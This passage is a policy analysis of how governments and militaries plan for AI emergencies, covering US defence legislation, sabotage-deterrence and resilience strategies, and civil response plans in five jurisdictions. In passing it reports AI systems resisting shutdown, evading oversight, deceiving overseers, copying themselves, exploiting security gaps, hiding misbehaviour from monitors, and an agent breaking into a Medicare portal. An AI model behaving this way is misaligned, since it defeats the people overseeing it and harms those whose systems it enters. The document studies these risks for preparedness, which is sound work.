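There is no clear public record that the department set up the committee by the deadline of 1 April 2026. Four weeks earlier, on 3 March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Pete Hegseth, the secretary, asking for a briefing within 60 days on the department's plans for the committee (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The lack of an announcement since then proves little, because the law does not require one and officials who already hold their posts can start meeting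 without a new office. The first thing the department must make public is the report due in January.

Even if the committee does everything the law requires, the United States could still lack a plan for an AI crisis. The committee's closest duty to contingency planning, on defensive options, covers only threats from foreign adversaries. The language on human override applies to the department's own systems. The law doesn't require the committee to consider what soldiers would do if an AI system escaped the control of an American company.

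The committee's duties also omit domestic conflict. They cover adoption, forecasts and adversaries, but not riots, sabotage of data centers or mass unemployment. This is a little odd because the National Guard has a seat, and governors regularly send Guard troops to disasters and riots. One explanation is that the Guard's vice chief sits on the committee as the counterpart of the other services' deputies. Many members of Congress would also be uneasy about asking the Pentagon to study political conflict among Americans. This omission means that the most senior military group with a legal duty to think about AGI has no duty to think about how the public might react to it.

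Banks wanted the committee to concentrate on China. Anyone planning for a rival's breakthrough would have to answer some of the questions in the letter. It asked how the department would notice if China were training advanced AI in secret data centers, and whether power use, cooling or chip shipments would reveal them. It also asked whether AI systems could become good enough at AI research to give one side a lasting lead, and how Americans would detect that China was close. Planners would call the answers assumptions and warning signs, and without them they would not know when to act.

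### Representative Harrigan's amendment

In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed something much closer to an order for contingency plans. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have added an "AGI Preparedness Initiative", under the chief digital and AI officer, to the defense act for fiscal 2027. Its definition of AGI also uses human experts as the benchmark, and the domains it names include weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion, research and self-improvement. Officials would define tiers of AGI, so planners would not have to agree on a single threshold.

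The proposed work resembles the ordinary planning cycle. Officials would run wargames and tabletop exercises, some of them secret, on how AGI could cause a sudden national security crisis, put existing operation plans at risk or create opportunities for the United States. They would write preparedness plans for those scenarios that cover how the department would work with AI developers, owners of large computing clusters and other parts of government. They would look for gaps in the department's authority, relationships and staffing that might stop it from carrying out the plans. Finally, they would have a year to work out with the Joint Staff and the regional and specialist commands how to bring their findings into military planning, including by updating existing contingency plans.

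Updates to existing operation plans may be the most valuable part of this work. A plan for a war in Asia assumes that ports, railways and communications will work well enough to deliver units in the right order. If AI lets an enemy find and exploit software flaws much faster, that assumption might fail in the first hours, and planners would have to change the deployment list even if no one ever builds AGI.

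Harrigan's text also avoids one weakness of the Crimson Contagion exercise, whose findings did not reach the people who could act on them in time. It would have had the same officials run the exercises, write the plans, search for gaps and recommend changes to Congress, including new laws, though Congress would still have had to act on the recommendations.

The amendment would also give this small office many other tasks, so it might well get to the crisis plans last. Officials would set up a cell to track China's AI programs, develop countermeasures, educate every general and admiral about AI, and study whether the government should build AGI itself in a single secure project. They would also consider handling the most dangerous AI systems somewhat like the Department of Energy handles nuclear weapons secrets. At least half the technical staff would need graduate training in AI or equivalent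 experience, and staff could spend 90 days or more working at AI companies.

The digital and AI office may also be the wrong choice. Its main job is to put AI into use, so its leaders have less reason to dwell on what could go wrong. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. But the digital and AI office probably has more people who understand the technology than any planning staff does, and Harrigan would have required it to work with the Joint Staff.

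In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief AI Office the Super Intelligence Office without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The renaming was part of a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, although some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The new name would not invalidate Harrigan's text, which also covers successor officials. But it makes planning a little harder, because a term that used to refer to a future threshold now applies to software already on soldiers' computers.

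### What happened to the amendment

The House adopted a Harrigan amendment in July 2026, though perhaps not the whole June text. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments, includes it as number 153, in a package that members approved by voice vote. The one-line summary mentions tracking China's AI capabilities and having a strategy for preparedness against adversaries' AI, but not AGI, wargames or contingency plans. Such summaries leave out a great deal, but members often revise amendments before they reach the floor, so the version that passed could be narrower than the June text.

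The House passed the full bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 14 July the Senate had failed, 50 to 46, to open debate on its own version, because Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran. The Senate version had still not advanced beyond committee in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. By early December, negotiators had nearly finished a compromise. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that they might release it within days, with three bills on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China attached. Until the text is released, nobody outside the negotiations can say whether it includes Harrigan's section. Some version of the bill will very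 likely become law, as one has every year for half a century.

Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed an amendment to address loss of control directly. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026) would have required the secretary to review catastrophic risks from the department's own use of advanced AI, including from systems that resist shutdown or evade oversight. It would also have banned the department from using systems that showed they could deceive their overseers or copy themselves without permission. The definition of "advanced" started at 10²³ computing operations in training, about a third of the usual estimate for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Nearly every model useful to the Pentagon would have exceeded that threshold, and many of them can deceive people in tests. The proposal does not seem to have reached the House floor. A version with the review but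 not the bans might have had a better chance.

Other parts of the fiscal 2027 bill focus more on using AI than on preparing for it. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a framework for putting new AI models into service quickly and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The Senate committee's version includes a department-wide system for AI agents and lets the Pentagon create a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The incident-reporting program could help planners a good deal, because a record of small failures is one of the few sources of evidence about what large ones would look like.

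The Pentagon is moving to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress. A memo published on 3 December 2026 set milestones for establishing it by October 2027, as reported in Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Commands write operation plans, so if this one survives, it would be a natural place to plan for autonomous systems that fail or fall into enemy hands, although its sponsors talk mostly about using such systems to fight.

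### The strategy of rapid adoption

Section 1535 and Harrigan's amendment are in tension with what the department's leaders have asked of it. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for building an "AI-first" fighting force. In it, he told the department to make new commercial models available to staff within about a month of release, and argued that moving too slowly is a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not quite do what their users intend. The policy includes projects to turn intelligence about foreign equipment into new weapons much faster, and department-wide access to models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

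Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. Before that, about 80,000 people in the department had used AI at all. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* also quotes Stanley's response to calls to slow AI development, that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, as MeriTalk reported in *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, but the request is in a separate spending package that now looks unlikely to pass.

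Adopting AI is arguably a form of preparation. Officers who use AI every day learn where it fails, so they will judge an adversary's AI better than officers who have only read about the technology. If the main danger is that a rival's forces become much more effective, delay is harmful, and waiting for perfect safeguards could take years.

Rapid adoption creates a new event to plan for. Two million people might depend on a handful of companies' models when the department has to switch one off in the middle of a crisis, because it is behaving strangely or an enemy has tampered with it. Section 1535 requires the committee to consider how people could override such systems, but someone would then have to do the work the system was doing. Military planners know how to handle this by writing a branch plan, keeping some staff in practice without the tool, and rehearsing the change. These steps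 cost little compared with the AI itself, but they take time away from adoption, and Hegseth's strategy gives commanders much stronger reasons to show that they have adopted AI than to prepare for losing it.

### Five problems that pull against each other

Most public thinking about what a military would do if another country were about to build AGI comes from outside the armed forces. RAND, which also runs exercises on AI crises, has published a good deal of it. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND set out the problem in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Their five are:

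- **Wonder weapons.** The first country with AGI might gain a sudden and decisive military advantage, for example a cyberattack good enough to stop an enemy from retaliating.
- **Broad shifts in power.** AGI might change economies and armies more gradually, in favor of whichever countries use it best, which may not be the ones that invent it.
- **Dangerous help for nonexperts.** AGI might guide people without special training through making biological or other weapons of mass destruction.
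- **Artificial entities with agency.** AI systems might act independently enough to become something like actors in world politics, possibly outside human control.
- **Instability.** Countries might go to war out of fear of losing the race, even if AGI turned out to be less powerful than they thought or never arrived.

Mitre and Predd mainly argue that solving one of these problems can make another worse. If a government locks away its best models to keep them from terrorists, its economy may adopt AI more slowly than a rival's. If it races to get a wonder weapon first, it alarms its rival and has less time to make its own systems controllable.

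The list is useful to planners because it discourages them from preparing in detail for only one version of a danger, as Britain did with influenza. But Mitre and Predd gave no probabilities, so the list doesn't help planners choose among five very different problems, and a staff with limited time can't give them all equal attention. Planners could look for measures that help with several of the problems. Better security at AI companies, for instance, would make it harder for both rival states and terrorists to steal a model.

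### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a more definite answer with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argued that the great powers are already heading for a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

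1. If one country gained sole control of AI far stronger than its rivals', or lost control of it, the others could be at its mercy or in mortal danger.
2. The others would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded.
3. They could do so fairly easily, because training a leading model takes large data centers that are hard to hide and easy to damage.
4. Each country knows this, so none has much to gain from making a dash for dominance.

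Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin with spying, then covertly interfere with training, for example by corrupting the data or code. It might go on to cyberattacks on power and cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. The three recommend that governments make this situation more stable by agreeing on what each step means, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see enough of one another's projects to avoid panic.

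The argument's strengths are that it does not depend on trust or a treaty and that it gives every country a reason to avoid the most reckless projects. Intelligence agencies and military hackers already know how to carry out some steps on the ladder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can also argue that they are mostly describing what worried states would do anyway, and that it is better to discuss it openly beforehand.

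Critics, some of them at RAND, reply that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison. A country deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate after an event that everyone would notice. Sabotage deterrence requires a country to attack first, based on intelligence about a computer program, and to judge correctly how close that program is to a dangerous threshold. Banks's questions to the Pentagon suggest that Americans are unsure they could make that judgment about China. If the decisive step were a better training method instead of a larger data center, there might be nothing visible to attack. If countries respond by dispersing or burying their data centers, the threat of sabotage weakens each year.

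After an attack on its data centers, a country may not know who was responsible or whether more attacks are coming. It could strike back against the attacker's data centers, power grid or satellites. Leaders might start a war to prevent a breakthrough that was still years away.

A sabotage threat would need about as much staff work as a war plan. Someone has to keep a list of targets, maintain access to them, watch for warning signs and tell the president what the other side would probably do next. There is no public evidence of whether any military has done this for AI, and one that had would have good reason to keep it secret. Harrigan's amendment came fairly close to asking for some of this work, since the proposed China cell would look for vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems that the United States could exploit.

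### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

RAND researchers have also proposed an alternative called AGI Rideout. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a country with submarines and hardened silos can ride out a first strike and still retaliate, so its leaders don't have to launch their missiles at the first alarm. For AI, the aim would be to survive a rival's AGI instead of preventing it.

Nuclear forces would presumably need communications that very capable hackers could not cut. Power companies and hospitals would need ways to operate manually. Armies would need stocks of munitions and spare parts that don't depend on vulnerable networks, and the country would need its own AI that was not too far behind.

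A large advantage of rideout over sabotage is that nobody has to decide quickly, on poor evidence, whether a rival is about to succeed. Rideout doesn't threaten anyone, so it gives a rival less reason to speed up. Most of its measures would also help against criminals, accidents and ordinary wars, much as local civil defense offices helped with tornadoes.

Resilience may not work. If AGI led quickly to much stronger systems, a country that got through the first month could still lose badly over the following year, and no one knows what defenses would be enough. A promise of resilience could also become what Lee Clarke called a fantasy document. The protection would be expensive, and private companies would have to do much of the work.

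The defensive measures look like the better place to start, because they are worth having even if the fears about AGI prove wrong. The strongest counterargument is that hardening a country's infrastructure takes many years, so a government that expected a rival's breakthrough in two might conclude that its only option was to threaten sabotage.

### Crisis plans as detailed as the nuclear war plan

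Another proposal is that governments should plan for an AI crisis in as much detail as the United States once planned for nuclear war in its Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Planners in Nebraska wrote the first version in 1960, and successive versions remained in force until 2003. The plans matched weapons with targets and set the timing of strikes so that American bombers and missiles would not destroy one another.

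Detailed advance plans are attractive because they save time. Planners wrote the SIOP in such detail because a president might have had less than half an hour to decide. An AI crisis could also develop faster than officials can meet, particularly if it involved software copying itself between data centers. It would then help a great deal if lawyers had already drafted the orders and technicians had tested whether they could carry them out.

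The SIOP's history is also a good reason not to copy it. The first version gave the president almost no choice, and American forces would have attacked China along with the Soviet Union even if China had stayed out of the war. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that this was not a good plan if it might not even be China's war. By planning in such detail, the planners had made a political decision without asking anyone, and perhaps without noticing. Kennedy's officials spent the next few years adding options.

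This method would suit an AI crisis less well than it suited nuclear war. Nuclear planners knew where the targets were and what the weapons did, and both changed slowly. Nobody knows what an AI emergency would look like, and leading models go out of date in months. As a compromise, planners could reasonably write full plans for the parts that change slowly, such as the legal authority over data centers and the procedure for shutting equipment down safely, and keep the parts that depend on the particular crisis as a concept plan with several options for leaders.

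### Britain, NATO and China

American debates are unusually public, and much less is visible elsewhere. Britain's Ministry of Defence publishes *Global Strategic Trends*, a long-range foresight study by its doctrine center. The 2024 edition looks ahead to 2055 and treats technology as one of the main forces for change. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 dealt with AI mainly as equipment, such as a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons. The British government said in its 2021 AI strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of AGI that does not share human aims. Public documents do not show which military headquarters, if any, would respond if that risk became real.

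NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. One of its six principles, "governability", is that allies should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Contingency planners also need this design rule, because an order to shut down a system only works if the system was built to allow it. NATO members have also agreed since 2014 that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, the alliance's promise of collective defense, deciding case by case. This would cover a hostile state's use of AI, but it is poorly suited to loss of control over an AI system, since there might be no attacker, and members could disagree about whether one of their own companies was to blame.

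The Chinese military has written about "intelligentized" warfare for years, and China's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In 2021 China sent the United Nations a paper calling for weapons to remain under human control. These documents show some of China's doctrine and diplomacy but almost nothing of its contingency plans. China's operation plans are at least as secret as America's, and its legislature does not publish amendments telling the armed forces to run wargames, so the lack of public evidence does not mean that no such plans exist. The two governments announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, which suggests that officials on both sides have at least considered the risk of misreading such an incident.

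### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, might have been well suited to studying advanced AI. For half a century it compared the long-term strengths and weaknesses of the United States and its rivals. Andrew Marshall, who ran it until 2015, became known for asking early about changes that others thought were remote, including the effect of computers and precision weapons on warfare. The office did not write operation plans, and its reports were mostly secret, but it could spend years on a question that had no deadline.

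In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to close the office and reassign its staff, and called for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's priorities. Critics of the closure said the Pentagon was giving up its best source of long-range thinking while competing with China. The office also had critics, notably Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, who had complained for years that it spent money on outside contractors and produced few actual net assessments.

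Both complaints could be right. An office that thinks slowly about distant problems is always hard to defend in budget meetings, and some of its work will be wasted. But forecasting advanced AI over several time horizons, as Section 1535 requires, is close to what Marshall's staff used to do. A committee of very senior officials that meets four times a year can commission and debate these forecasts but can't produce them. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, also found members of Congress worried that the Pentagon was not using powers they had already given it. Unless a rebuilt office or some other permanent staff takes over the forecasting, there is no guarantee that it will continue after the committee's mandate ends.

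## What emergency plans do civil governments have for AI?

Civil agencies publish enough about their planning to compare countries. The table compares five jurisdictions as of early December 2026. It shows whether an emergency plan names AI, who is responsible for the plan, what triggers it, what officials could then do, and whether anyone has rehearsed it.

| | Does a plan name AI? | Who is responsible? | What triggers it? | What powers follow? | Any exercise? |
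|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, the national plan of February 2025 | Unclear from outside; a separate guide gives companies the first steps | Four severity levels, in the guide for companies | General powers under the emergency law | No public record |
| United Kingdom | No; AI counts as a chronic risk | No published lead for an AI emergency; a new Cabinet committee covers AI | Serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Temporary regulations | A red team tested general capabilities in 2026 |
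| United States | No; a cyber plan would apply | The FBI, CISA and intelligence agencies | A major cyber incident | No new ones | A four-hour tabletop in 2024 |
| European Union | No; a law on reporting instead | The AI Office receives the reports | A serious incident | Fines, and restricting or recalling a model | No public record |
| Australia | No; the cyber plan is closest | The cybersecurity minister and Home Affairs | A breach of systems or data | Some powers over critical infrastructure | No public record |

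Most of these governments expect to handle an AI crisis under a plan for something else, usually a cyberattack. This is defensible because ambulance crews and grid engineers do much the same work whatever caused the injury or blackout, and writing a separate plan for every possible cause would soon produce more plans than anyone would read. It is less defensible when the cause is still active. If an AI system is copying itself between rented machines, someone has to find the machines and get them switched off, and a hospital's or power company's emergency plan doesn't help with that.

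### China

China's new National Emergency Response Plan, issued in February 2025, lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security as an area for monitoring and prevention. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take the entry as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. Other evidence supports this reading. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, and official guidance on AI safety includes loss of control among the risks.

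The entry connects AI to a system that Chinese officials already use for floods and epidemics. The Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, applied the same phases to generative AI in a guide for companies that offer it to the public. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering, and into four levels of severity. Under the guide, companies should prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly on what they find, and assess their response afterward.

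The guide is only a recommendation, and it mostly covers what the company should do. It is hard to tell from outside which agency would take over if the company could not cope. The most likely is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which already registers public AI services and requires a security assessment before release. These controls probably make a special emergency power less necessary in China than elsewhere, because a company that needs official approval to operate will usually follow informal instructions.

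Zhang and colleagues concede that Chinese rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures. They want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific precautions if tests show that a model has passed a dangerous threshold. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The proposal is sensible, but it would strengthen the first two phases and leave the response phase largely unchanged.

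Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors, calls China the only country with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. That overstates China's planning if a plan has to set out who would do what and under what authority. But China has put AI on the national list and told companies how to start, which is more than the other four governments have done.

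### Britain

Britain's method of assessing risk tends to keep AI off its list of emergencies. The National Security Risk Assessment, the document behind the public risk register, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. It also treats AI as a chronic risk that makes other dangers worse. As a result, nobody has to write a worst-case scenario for a sudden AI emergency. Officials did write one for a new infectious disease, though they did it badly.

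The two-year horizon is probably a bigger obstacle than the likelihood floor. A danger that officials expect in six years will not enter the assessment for another four, and the remaining two years may be too short to pass a law, hire specialists and test the arrangements. The floor of one in 100,000 a year is so low that few people who think loss of control is possible at all would estimate a lower likelihood. But assessors need a number, and expert estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

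The horizon stops departments from filling the register with remote possibilities while neglecting floods. Treating AI as a chronic risk made sense when the main worries were lost jobs and disinformation, but it makes less sense after a year in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers within hours or days.

Two newer pieces of work avoid some of these problems. In the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, officials examined all 23 of Britain's response capabilities, meaning the things government must be able to do in a crisis, and for the first time a red team challenged the results. This kind of test depends much less on correctly guessing what will cause a crisis. In June 2026 the government published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible worlds, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". Mengesha and colleagues object that the scenarios explore possible futures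 without working out what the government would need to be able to do in them. This is more a fair description than a criticism, since scenarios are not plans, but it means that different teams have studied what the British state can do and what AI might do. An obvious next step would be to test the 23 capabilities against the Take-off scenario.

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A committee at that level can settle which department leads in an emergency, which officials should decide beforehand but often don't. The committee is too new to have produced anything.

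The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives UK ministers broad powers to make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting money, energy or electronic communications. Ministers had never used these powers before the pandemic, and even then they relied mainly on public health law. Drafting an order to an AI company under untried powers would be difficult in the middle of a crisis, so someone should draft it now.

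### Reporting duties in Europe and the American states

The European Union has focused on making companies report incidents to officials. Under the AI Act, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The Act also sets a separate reporting duty for makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or medical devices, though this matters less in a crisis involving a leading model. That duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules.

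A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents under the Act. Companies that follow it have two days to report an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Other harms have their own deadlines. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason company lawyers might give for waiting. A company that doesn't follow the code must still comply with the Act in some other way.

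The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. This is the clearest published power over a model itself among the five jurisdictions. But lawmakers designed it for unsafe products, and the process could be slow because both sides present evidence and arguments. The 27 national governments are responsible for police, hospitals and power grids, so the EU could receive a prompt report but have no responders of its own to send.

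In the United States, the laws requiring AI developers to report incidents are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Other reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates help after earthquakes and wildfires, so emergency planners at least see them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

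These laws give a government the warning that most emergency plans need before they can start. The response then depends on whether the official who reads the report knows whom to call. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, says in its incident framework that responders who cannot see what an AI system is doing may have to shut down far more than necessary, and that shutdown could itself become an emergency.

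### The American "black"-level plan

After a run of outages disrupted flights and banks, Matthews reported in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Newsweek, November 2026) that the United States had drawn up plans for a catastrophic cyberattack. These are the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 and a draft update from December 2024.

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, wrote the draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), which carries a notice that it is "pre-decisional" and does not represent the government's final position. The public had until February 2025 to comment, and Newsweek still described the plan as a draft 21 months later.

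The plan grades incidents from level 0 (white), for an unconfirmed or insignificant event, to level 5 (black), for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. In a major incident, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would coordinate the federal agencies. The FBI would investigate and counter the threat, CISA would help the victims, and intelligence officials would assess who was responsible. Each agency would act under its existing powers.

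This is the closest thing to a published federal contingency plan for an AI emergency. It would probably work well enough if criminals or a foreign state used AI to attack the power grid, but it fits loss of control of an AI system less well. In that case, the FBI might have to counter software belonging to an American company while the company was also trying to stop it. The most useful help would come from the company's engineers, and the most useful orders would go to cloud providers.

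There has been at least one related exercise, a four-hour tabletop that CISA ran with private companies in June 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes it as a simulated attack on a system that used AI, so the AI was the target rather than the attacker.

### Progress on the AI Action Plan

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a short passage on emergencies. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes it. The plan called for the government to work AI into "existing incident response doctrine" so that AI failures would disrupt critical services as little as possible. NIST, the agency that writes many American technical standards, was to lead this work with industry.

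More than 400 people attended the workshop on 14 May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they identified several ways ordinary methods for handling a computer break-in can fail with AI. Security teams usually contain an intruder by disconnecting the affected machine, but an AI agent may hold passwords and permissions for many services, so it can keep operating elsewhere. Investigators like to reproduce a fault, but an AI system may respond differently the second time. Standard monitoring tools may also miss when an agent's behavior changes.

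NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, which many American organizations follow. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part of the revised guide for cyberattacks involving AI and another for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. It may also hold tabletop exercises.

The main finished product is a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published on 16 October 2026, fifteen months after the Action Plan. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that NIST presented them as progress on the plan. The practices cover incidents that occur while companies are training or testing AI agents. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that get around its operator's rules or oversight. Misbehavior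 caused by a hacker tricking the agent does not count, because the agent was following somebody's instructions. The agencies define a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

Under the practices set out in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should assume that agents will often find and exploit security gaps, keep logs where agents cannot alter them, and shut down a misbehaving agent automatically while pausing similar ones. Both people and AI models from a different family than the one that misbehaved should check the key facts. After an incident in training, companies should avoid restarting in a way that makes future misbehavior harder to detect. Training that penalizes only the misbehavior a monitor catches can teach a model to hide it.

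This is good technical advice, and a company that followed it would be much better prepared. But it includes little about what the government would do. Under it, companies should meet their legal reporting duties and may also volunteer information to NIST and the National Security Agency.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In 2026 the White House also made arrangements with the AI companies, nearly all of them voluntary. An executive order in June created a framework for developers to give the government access to their leading models 30 days before releasing them to anyone else. A classified benchmark decides which models qualify. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that the order forbids agencies to turn this into mandatory approval, and that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order also created a clearinghouse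 for AI and cybersecurity. Thirty days' warning would help CISA prepare for a model that is unusually good at hacking, but it does not address accidents during training or testing, when the worst known incidents of 2026 happened.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the text leaves legislation for later, and the president called the accord "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that government officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed that the companies would have an internal team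 and an auditor by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These controls might prevent an emergency, but none of them sets out what people outside the companies should do in one.

Trump signed two executive orders on the same day. One created a website for federal services, and the other ordered a switch to the term "super intelligence," as described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon later applied the term to its AI office. For now, the new term legally covers the same systems as the old one, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, but the order called for a proposed new definition within 60 days.

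The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is the body most likely to produce a civil plan. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the federal personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. None of the four runs an emergency agency. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force will look at risks to energy, transportation, water and emergency services, and coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

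The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period that should end in mid-February 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last subject could include loss of control.

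The most practical item is a reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, will build it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. The Force's leaders also told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require companies to notify the government. For now, the Force would have to act on its threat through its members' existing powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power to sue a company that has misled its customers.

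Democratic Representative Lori Trahan argued that the Force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. A president can dissolve a task force as easily as he created it, and the reporting system might end too. But the Force can agree on procedures in weeks, while Congress might take years. The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which will be the department's main point of contact with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its work as mostly coordinating investigations and lawsuits, which usually come after an emergency is over.

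### Australia's crisis framework

The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework assigns each kind of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan. For cyber incidents, these are the cybersecurity minister, the Department of Home Affairs and the Australian Cyber Response Plan. The National AI Plan of December 2025 committed the government to handling AI incidents under this framework instead of creating a new one.

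Grundy and Sadler object that AI does not fit the framework, which defines a cyber incident as an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, no system has been breached, so it is unclear which minister leads. They want AI to have its own category, with a plan that brings AI developers and data center operators into the government's crisis meetings before their help is needed. The plan would specify who can ask for a model to be withdrawn or a system to be isolated, and what would stop working as a result.

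They also want Australia's critical infrastructure law to clearly cover the operators of high-end AI computing. At present the government can, as a last resort, direct the owners of critical infrastructure during a serious cyberattack. It would help to know beforehand whether this power covers the data center where a dangerous model is running, though that data center may well be in another country.

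Good Ancestors campaigns for this kind of reform, and its examples are hypothetical. Australia did not have to wait long for a real one.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal run by Services Australia, the agency that pays Australians' health and welfare benefits. The government learned of it in September. Information Age reported that the prime minister said the direct effects were minor and called the incident "completely unacceptable".

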